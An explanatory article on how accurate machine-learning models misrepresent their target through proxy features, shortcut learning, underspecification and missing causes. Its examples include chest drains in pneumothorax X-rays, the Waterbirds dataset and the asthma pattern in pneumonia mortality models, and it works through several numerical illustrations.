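# Proxy features and missing causes: how accurate learned models misrepresent their target

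## What does it mean for an accurate model to misrepresent its target?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new ones, for instance to estimate whether a patient has a disease. Developers usually judge a model by how well its estimates match the recorded answers. A model can pass that test and still misrepresent what its developers wanted to know. It may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the thing of interest, or lack a variable that helps cause the outcome. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from medicine.

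In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets trapped inside the chest, around the lung, and presses on it. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a neural network for detecting pneumothorax. Many of the cases the network had missed had no drain, because it was responding partly to the drain itself. This worked well on average, since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. But a patient with a drain has already had treatment and is usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the network did worst on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

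### Target, label and inputs

The *target* is the quantity or state that the developers want the model to capture, in this case whether there is air around the lung. The *label* is the recorded value that the model learns to predict, and the *inputs* are the data it uses to make the prediction, here the pixels of the X-ray.

The target and the label are easy to confuse, and in the pneumothorax case they differ. The X-rays came from NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software extracted the disease labels from written reports, as *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes, so each label is a program's interpretation of a radiologist's opinion. That opinion may not have come from the image alone. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that a radiologist's report can draw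 on blood tests and other results that the X-ray does not show.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) treats this gap as normal in medical imaging. Nobody observes the underlying condition directly, so developers train on a stand-in. Even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data, would reproduce that data's flaws.

A *proxy* is a variable that correlates with the target and takes its place. The drain, which is an input, and the label extracted from a report are both proxies. Developers often have little choice but to use a proxy label. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare who had to predict things like the "authenticity" of a student's writing or a patient's "healthcare need". No database has a column for either, so they built labels from the data they had. Sometimes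 they swapped one candidate label for another because the first was too hard to predict, which raises the model's score but doesn't necessarily bring the label closer to the target.

A model can use a proxy without making a mistake. A *reliable proxy* correlates with the target throughout the training data, whether or not it does so elsewhere. It becomes a *shortcut*, as the chest drain does, when a model uses it in place of the intended evidence and the correlation fails in some setting where the model will be used.

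### What a held-out test can measure

The *training distribution* is the population and conditions from which the training data came. Developers normally split their data at random, fit the model on one part, and set aside another part, the held-out test set, until training is over.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the model's estimates. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but using the model would then steer even women at extreme risk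 away from the more extensive operation.

Checking calibration reveals that sort of error. A model is calibrated if about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the condition, and likewise for other risks. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two models of heart-disease risk on data from two million people in the United Kingdom. The models' AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

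A model can do well on both measures without using any information about the lung. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Share with pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| No drain | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

A rule that checks only for a drain could output 64% if there is one and 2.3% if there isn't. It would be perfectly calibrated on this archive. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumothorax above a random patient without, with ties counting half. The chance that the first has a drain and the second does not is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the chance of a tie is 0.23, so the AUROC is a respectable 0.875.

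A held-out test from the same archive does not reveal the rule's dependence on drains. If 300 of the X-rays are set aside at random, they will contain drains and collapsed lungs in roughly the same proportions as the rest, so the rule will again have an AUROC of about 0.875 and look calibrated. The test correctly confirms that drains and pneumothorax occur together in this archive. But in an emergency department where 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and nobody has a drain yet, the rule assigns every patient a risk of 2.3%. Its AUROC falls to 0.5, and the stated risk is less than a quarter of the real 10%. A difference like this between the training distribution and the conditions of use is called a *distribution shift*.

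Real networks behave in much the same way, though less starkly. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reports that ordinary training calibrates predictions for patients with and without drains to each group's disease rate in the training data. Where those rates no longer hold, the model is overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. One of the paper's networks had an AUROC of 0.995 on cases where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226, far worse than guessing, on cases where only one was present.

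Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy version of the problem by training a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures, since the network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Neither testing on pictures with the same layout nor collecting more of them can show which rule the network learned.

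The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing on patients from another place, time or setting. It helps only if the link between the proxy and the target doesn't hold in the new setting. The model's score would be just as misleadingly high at a second hospital that also takes most of its X-rays after inserting the drain.

### Causes, effects and hidden confounders

Whether a link will break depends on what produces it, and a causal graph is a compact way to write that down. Castro and colleagues call A a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values, with everything else held fixed, changes the likelihood of B. The graph then has an arrow from A to B. Leaving the arrow out also makes a claim, that A has no direct effect on B.

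Three small graphs are enough for most of what follows. The first and third adapt an example from Jones and colleagues.

- **A cause of the outcome:** smoking → bladder cancer. Smoking more raises the risk of cancer, and getting cancer does not turn anyone into a smoker.
- **An effect of the outcome:** pneumothorax → chest drain. The collapsed lung is the reason for the drain. Editing the drain out of the X-ray would leave the lung as it was.
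- **A hidden confounder of both:** deafness ← age → bladder cancer. Ageing makes both more likely, so deaf people have more bladder cancer, though neither condition does anything to the other.

Age in the last graph is a confounder, a common cause of two other variables. If the records don't include age, it is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both the model's inputs and the outcome.

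Smoking, the drain and deafness all predict their outcomes, and a table of past cases does not show which causal graph produced it. The differences appear when circumstances change. The drain stops being informative if doctors no longer insert drains and take X-rays afterwards. Deafness is informative only while patients differ in age, so it would not help predict bladder cancer in a clinic where everyone is seventy. A correlation can also change sign. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) draw a graph in which a confounder affects both the diagnosis and a second attribute, and both leave traces in the image. In their illustration, the correlation between the two reverses from the training data to the test data, so a model that has learned to use the attribute predicts worse than if it had ignored it.

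An input can be dependable without being a cause of what it predicts. A reader commenting on *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gave the example of siblings' eye colour. One sibling's eye colour predicts the other's without affecting it, because both come from the parents, and the correlation is fairly stable.

### Three routes to error

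The chest drain illustrates the first route, a proxy among the inputs. The image contains the information the developers wanted the model to use, but it also contains a feature that is easier to use and happens to correlate with that information.

In the second route, a cause is missing from the inputs. The model then assigns the missing cause's effect to whatever recorded variable moves with it. For example, a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because the inputs did not show the extra care they had received. If the missing cause is unrelated to the inputs, the predictions are just less precise, at least while the cause's typical level stays the same, but that level often changes. Van Calster and colleagues observed in 2019 that disease rates differ between hospitals and regions for reasons that a model's predictors only partly explain, and that a model from a place where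 the disease is common tends to overstate the risk where it is rare.

The third is a label that is a proxy for the target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives an example from criminal justice, where the target is whether a person commits another offence and the label is whether the police arrest that person again. The harm from using a proxy label depends on the kind of error in it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a causal framework for such labels, notes that the target can still be estimated without bias if the error is purely random. This is not possible if the error depends on the true outcome, and generally not possible if the error differs between groups, as when police arrest Black and white defendants at different rates.

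A model can misrepresent its target in more than one way at once, and a test that reveals one problem may miss another. Testing the model on emergency patients without drains would reveal that it relies on drains. It would not reveal a bad label if the emergency department records the label with the same errors, because the score compares predictions with labels, not with the target.

### Why this is not overfitting

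Held-out tests were designed to detect overfitting, which happens when a model is too complex for the amount of data and fits random noise in the training examples. The held-out examples have different noise, so the model scores lower on them. Training on more data of the same kind helps.

Steinhardt contrasts this with *model mis-specification*, in which no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. The illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. For example, if the true relation is y = x² and many training points are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. Within that range, the line is never off by more than 1/6 and accounts for about 94% of the variation in y. It does equally well on held-out points from the same range. At x = 3, though, it predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9. More training points between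 0 and 1 would only estimate the same line more precisely. Training on points between 2 and 3 instead would have produced a line with a slope of 5 rather than 1.

Another commenter on the essay objected that a capable learner would try other curves until it found the quadratic. That is a fair objection to the line example, but a model that is missing a cause stays mis-specified however flexible it is, because flexibility cannot supply a variable that nobody recorded. Lack of flexibility was not the problem with the pneumothorax network either. A large network can represent the look of a collapsed lung, but in the training data the drain was also a good predictor of the label.

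Steinhardt is mainly concerned with targets that nobody observes, such as a person's preferences, and proposes a stricter standard under which a model should predict well across a wide variety of situations, including ones where somebody intervenes. Steinhardt concedes that it is less clear how to train a model to meet this standard, because there are typically no data from situations that did not happen.

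## Why does training favour a proxy over a cause?

Most models learn by *empirical risk minimisation*, in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the average error on the pooled training examples as low as it can. This procedure does not distinguish a cause of the outcome from an effect of it. If an effect predicts the outcome better than a cause does, the model with the lowest average error will rely mainly on the effect.

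### When the proxy is the better predictor

A small regression illustrates this. Let C be a cause of an outcome Y, with mean 0 and variance 1. Other, unrecorded influences add noise of variance 1, so Y = C + noise and Y has variance 2. The proxy S is an effect of the outcome, like the chest drain. It equals Y plus a small error of variance 0.25, so S has variance 2.25. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of C.

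Both C and S can serve as estimates of Y. C misses by the unrecorded influences (variance 1) and S by its own error (variance 0.25). The best way to combine them here is to weight each by one divided by its error variance, which gives weights of 1 and 4. Scaled to add up to one, that is

prediction = 0.2C + 0.8S.

The mean squared error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2. Predicting from C alone gives an error of 1.0, so the proxy removes four-fifths of it. S reduces the error this much because it also reflects the unrecorded influences, and C contains no information about them.

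Now suppose S keeps its variance but loses its link to Y, as if someone had shuffled the S column. The prediction error is then 0.8C + noise − 0.8S, so the mean squared error is 0.64 + 1 + 1.44 = 3.08.

| Prediction | Error, S intact | Error, S broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2C + 0.8S | 0.20 | 3.08 |
| C alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always the mean | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the proxy is broken, the "best" model does worse than no model at all. If a share q of cases is broken, its average error is 0.2 + 2.88q, which reaches 1.0, the error from using C alone, at q = 0.28. So until about 28% of cases are broken, anyone who looks only at the average will prefer the model that uses the proxy, even though its average error on broken cases is about three times what C alone would give.

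Including broken cases in the training data helps, but the weight on S reaches zero only when every case is broken. If 10% of the training cases are broken, the best weights are 0.44 for C and 0.63 for S. If half are broken, they are 0.88 and 0.25.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a structural failure, because a model needs the proxy to get the best held-out score. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so the ink carried extra information, as S does.

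Tuning a model for its held-out score doesn't remove the problem either. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Developers usually choose the penalty's strength to minimise held-out error. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the strength that does so lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the proxy. A somewhat weaker penalty would reduce that reliance but worsen the held-out score.

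### When the intended feature is good enough

In the regression, the proxy adds information that the cause lacks. Networks also rely on proxies that add nothing. The best-known example is Waterbirds, an image task in which a network must tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it to study this reliance in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 5% against a forest, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

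In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The lowest of these four accuracies is the *worst-group accuracy*. A standard pretrained network, trained further on Waterbirds, classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighted to match the training proportions) and 60.0% on the worst group.

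The background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images, while the bird gives it for all of them because the species determines the label. A network can therefore reach a low average error without using the background, so the reason it uses the background must lie in how networks learn. Geirhos and colleagues regard many of deep learning's problems as symptoms of this reliance on proxies, and suspect that it affects learning systems in general, including biological ones. In 1904, for example, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious signals from its trainer.

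### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complicated ones would also fit. Several researchers had proposed it as the reason networks generalise so well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined the harm it can do. They measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the two classes as well as possible using that feature alone. If all the positive examples lie on one side and all the negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands, the classifier needs four.

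In one experiment, each example had 50 inputs, one simple and 49 five-band, and any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the inputs between examples to see which ones the networks relied on. Shuffling the simple input reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple input and trained again with the same amount of data, the networks learned the five-band inputs and reached 100% accuracy.

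The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. Zeros always appeared above cars and ones above trucks. Four well-known network designs reached 100% accuracy by using the digit, and scrambling the vehicles had no effect. Yet one of the designs could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues then changed the simple input so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while the complex inputs still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple input, and scored about 95% on held-out data when 100% was possible. Relying on the proxy therefore lowered the score even on the training distribution, whereas in the regression it improved the held-out score.

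Training favours a proxy because of how it starts. Gradient descent, the usual method, begins with small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. An input on which one class sits at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1 separates the classes perfectly, but it has no straight-line correlation with the label, so early updates barely change its weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on a simple input grow while those on a three-band input like this one stay close to their starting values.

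Banded inputs are artificial, and the idea that proxies in real data are simple in this sense is a conjecture. Later work also found the bias less absolute. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features keep some predictive power when the simple features apply only to certain subgroups, much as a decision tree makes further splits after the first. The optimiser may matter too. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple proxy, while those trained with Adam, a variant that scales the step for each weight separately, made more use of the complex intended features. That result may not carry over to other tasks, because Shah and colleagues saw the extreme bias with several optimisers.

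*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a broader explanation than simplicity alone. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (roughly, how easily a network can pick it up). A network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. According to the paper's theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one nonlinear hidden layer but absent in a linear network.

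### Gradient starvation

A second mechanism comes from cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. Each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives to the right answer, so examples the network already gets right with confidence have almost no further influence.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 950 of 1,000 bird images have the expected background. At the start, p is 0.5 for every image, so the total pull towards using the bird's shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Once the network has learned the background and become 95% confident in the label that goes with it, the 950 typical images each pull with a strength of 0.05 and the 50 exceptions with 0.95, so the total drops to 47.5 + 47.5 = 95. If the network then memorises the 50 exceptions by their incidental details, it can become nearly certain about every image,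 and the remaining pull almost disappears. The network then has a perfect training score even though it has learned little about birds.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof covers two features and two classes, in networks so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their parameters.

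Their clearest demonstration uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, the common regularisation methods and a switch to Adam all failed to restore the curve.

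Pezeshki and colleagues also retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows. The book contains everything it would need to learn chess, but once it has learned to follow the arrows, the examples provide no reason to learn anything else.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. It uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while one that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a model that read every digit perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. Colour therefore predicts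 the training labels better than the digits do, and a model would favour it for the same reason as in the regression, with or without starvation.

Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, avoided this complication by making the intended feature predict the label perfectly. Their model still classified most examples by the shortcut and memorised the rest, reaching a training loss of around one billionth. They attribute this to gradient descent's tendency, when many boundaries would separate the training data perfectly, to move towards the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

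In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a simple linear model with the largest possible margin. If every feature predicts the training labels perfectly, each contributes to the decision in proportion to the square of its magnitude. A background signal twice as strong as the bird signal therefore counts four times as much, so the model mislabels a bird on the wrong background.

Margins cannot be the whole explanation. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large outputs to keep the network from becoming so confident. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved for linear networks that shortcuts can still dominate the decision under such a penalty. They attribute this to the spread of the data. When examples that share a feature also vary a good deal among themselves, the features shared by the largest groups keep the most influence, even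 after training has finished.

### The order in which features are learned

Simplicity bias and gradient starvation both depend on the network learning the proxy early. In the theory that Lim and colleagues use, which describes very wide networks trained on squared error, the remaining error along each direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures the direction's strength. If one direction is ten times as strong as another, 63% of the error along the weaker one remains when 99% of the error along the stronger one has gone. Directions shared by many examples tend to be strong, and a background that matches the label in 95% of images is likely to be one of them.

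How often the proxy agrees with the label also matters. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a simplified network learns the proxy first if the proxy's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where α is the share of examples in which the proxy agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the proxy needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature.

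Features that a network learns first can also hold back those it learns later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself, and adds a simpler proxy. It proves that the proxy competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it. When the proxy has the strongest possible correlation with the label, it always comes to dominate.

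Results on Waterbirds illustrate the order in which a real network learns. After one pass through the training images, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average test accuracy of 93.8%, but it was right on only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%. After 300 passes, the network classified all of the worst group's training images correctly but only 60.0% of that group's test images, so much of the later improvement was memorisation.

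*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the order to test whether it makes a difference. The task was to name a shape whose texture usually matched it. With normal training, a small convolutional network was right on 89.4% of matching images but only 5.6% of images where shape and texture conflicted. When training began with random textures, it scored 87.7% and 81.2%. A small vision transformer had the same problem and also improved when texture was less informative early on. Degrading the images while leaving the texture informative helped less. The networks were small and the images synthetic, but the result suggests that early training can determine which feature a network relies on.

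### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes the training data do not favour any one solution. If the regression had no noise, C, Y and S would always be equal, and any weights on C and S that add up to one would predict perfectly. But if S later lost its link to Y, the error would be 2b², where b is the weight on S. A model with b = 0 would still be perfect, one with b = 0.5 would have an error of 0.5, and one with b = 1 would have an error of 2, twice that of always guessing the mean. All three would have zero error on a held-out test from the original data.

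D'Amour and colleagues named this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained the same model several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then ran "stress tests" on the models, such as testing them on altered images or scoring them separately for each patient group. Held-out scores were about the same across the models, but stress-test results varied. They found this in every area they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

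Underspecification differs from a structural failure because the result varies between training runs. The original regression has one best model, and everyone who trains on enough data will get it, along with its weakness. When the problem is underspecified, one run may produce a model that is safe to use and the next may not, and the held-out score can't distinguish them.

Work on simplicity bias suggests that training often favours some equally good models over others, although D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among them as arbitrary. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks of different sizes and designs came to rely on the same simple feature. The effect of the random seed seems to depend on the network. Alavi trained each of several networks three times with different seeds on a version of Waterbirds with two proxies. The worst-group accuracy of one small vision transformer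 had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points across runs, compared with 1.4 for a common convolutional network.

### More data, larger models and pretraining

More data can move a network either away from a proxy or towards one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description length under a given rule is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each example. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits to state and 0.2 bits per example to correct. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 3,000 examples, after which the shape rule does.

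Experiments on coloured digits tested the idea. With more data, networks did switch from colour to shape. A second version of the task added watermarks that were hard to learn but identified which setting an image came from. Networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and then switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would be no use in a new setting. Across the variations tested, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real features overlap more than these did, and even here the networks changed over gradually, so the theory is better at predicting where a switch occurs than at describing the model during the transition.

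The theory also suggests that pretraining should help. A network that has already learned to recognise shapes from other images needs fewer bits to encode a rule about shapes, so it should learn such a rule from less data.

Early evidence suggested that making models larger would not stop them relying on proxies. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that when training gave extra weight to rare groups, larger models did worse on their worst group than smaller models did. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on that group.

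Alavi's results from November 2026 look better for large pretrained models. In the two-proxy version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and a photo agency's watermark goes with the label in 90%. Six pretrained networks had these worst-group accuracies after ordinary training:

| Network | Pretraining data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 54.7% |
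| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 65.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet, 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 69.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 81.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 81.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images with captions | 85.4% |

None of the six networks stopped using the proxies. The same networks reached between 97.1% and 99.4% when Alavi trained them on edited images that broke both correlations, so the birds were not too hard to recognise. The table can't separate the effects of size and pretraining, because the larger networks mostly had more varied pretraining data, and the two ResNets were trained with a different optimiser from the rest. The two B/16 networks are the same size, however, and pretraining on captions brought no advantage over ImageNet there.

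Models can even learn the proxy during pretraining. CLIP can classify images without further training if it has a text description of each class. When Alavi described the classes by species, the two CLIP models scored 73.6% and 83.5% on the worst group. When the descriptions mentioned habitats, the models scored 32.8% and 34.5%. Neither model had been trained on Waterbirds, so both had already learned the association between birds and backgrounds in pretraining.

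Still, pretraining changes the kind of problem developers have. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added proxies, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. It scored 99.2% on held-out pictures and 0.0% on the worst group. Retraining only its last layer, on pictures with the correlations broken, raised worst-group accuracy only to 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals. The same retraining brought a pretrained ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on the bird task to 95.7%, because that network could already recognise the birds and its last layer had been giving too much weight to other features.

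## What happens when a cause of the outcome is missing from the data?

Retraining can help a model that gives too much weight to a proxy, but it cannot add a cause that is missing from the data. The best-known example is a pneumonia project from the 1990s, where the missing cause was the treatment patients received.

### The asthma rule

Some people with pneumonia need a hospital, while others recover at home on antibiotics. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) tried to predict which patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. They compared eight types of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died.

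All these patients had been in hospital, which the researchers knew was a weakness. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) pointed out that any model built on such data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption for practical reasons, but understood that any model would need testing before doctors relied on it.

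Ambrosino and colleagues' program learned if-then rules about pneumonia patients, such as one that rated those under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that fewer of them died. The models' inputs included asthma but not intensive care, so a model could recommend sending asthmatics home even though their lower death rate depended on that care.

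The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The group still considered the networks too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma. The researchers also knew ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known to correct it.

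The group may have given up less accuracy than the gap between those two scores. In a 2005 follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues report that logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how its variables were selected. In the 1997 comparison, which counted deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

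Intensive care is a plausible explanation for the asthma pattern, but it may not be the only one. Caruana and his co-authors do not break down the asthmatics' death rates by treatment. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis who were already in intensive care. After adjustment for other differences, those with stable asthma died at about 0.65 times the rate of those without asthma over 28 days. Admission to intensive care cannot explain that gap. But sepsis is a different condition from pneumonia, and patients having an asthma attack were more likely to die in intensive care than patients without asthma.

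### How a missing treatment reverses a sign

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a harmful condition can look protective. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Asthma adds 10 percentage points to the risk, and intensive care subtracts 15. Doctors send 95% of asthmatics to intensive care, and nobody else. Among 2,000 asthmatics, the results are:

| | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
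|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,900 | 10 + 10 − 15 = 5% | 95 |
| No intensive care | 100 | 10 + 10 = 20% | 20 |
| All asthmatics | 2,000 | 5.75% | 115 |

If the data records who has asthma but not who received intensive care, a model will fit an asthma effect of 10 − 15 × 0.95 = −4.25 points. It will therefore predict a 5.75% risk of death for asthmatics, although 20% of them would die if doctors sent them all home.

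The size of this apparent effect depends on what share of asthmatics doctors send to intensive care, even though asthma itself is equally dangerous whatever they do. If they sent two-thirds, asthma would seem to make no difference, and if they sent half, it would seem to add 2.5 points.

The general formula compares two regressions. The "long" one includes both the recorded variable x and the missing variable z:

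y = α + βx + γz + noise.

The "short" one leaves out z. If z rises by δ on average when x rises by one unit, the short regression's coefficient on x is

β + γδ.

The extra term γδ is the *omitted-variable bias*. In the example, β is 10, γ is −15 and δ is 0.95. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the formula for any number of variables and traces a special case to 1925. When the model has other inputs, δ is the association between x and z that remains after adjusting for them. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that when two groups are compared, the bias depends on how much they still differ in the omitted variable after that adjustment. Recording how ill each patient was would therefore reduce the bias only to the extent that it accounted for who went to intensive care.

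Leaving out a variable causes no bias if it has no effect on the outcome (γ = 0) or is unrelated to x (δ = 0). If doctors had sent the same share of asthmatics as of other patients to intensive care, the fitted effect of asthma would have been the correct 10 points.

### What a readable model revealed

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that people can inspect. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, along with a few terms for pairs of features, and each curve or term can be graphed. On these data, the model was slightly more accurate (AUROC 0.857) than logistic regression (0.843) and even than random forests (0.846), which are harder to inspect.

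It found the same asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, but they did not confirm this.

The graphs also revealed a problem with how the hospitals' data were stored. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. Cooper and colleagues (1997) explain that the database recorded both normal and missing results as zero. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, was also associated with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. If so, the model was partly using doctors' unrecorded impressions of their patients.

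Caruana and colleagues mention several ways to try to repair the asthma problem. The table applies them to the invented example, assuming one patient in ten has asthma. The right answer for an asthmatic without intensive care is 20%.

| Repair | Risk given to asthmatics | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the asthma input and retrain | About 9.6%, the overall average | Still far too low, and related inputs such as wheezing may pick up the same pattern |
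| Retrain without asthmatics | 10% | The model treats asthmatics like everyone else, having seen none |
| Label every asthmatic as having died | 100% | Confuses receiving care with dying, and hides differences between asthmatics |
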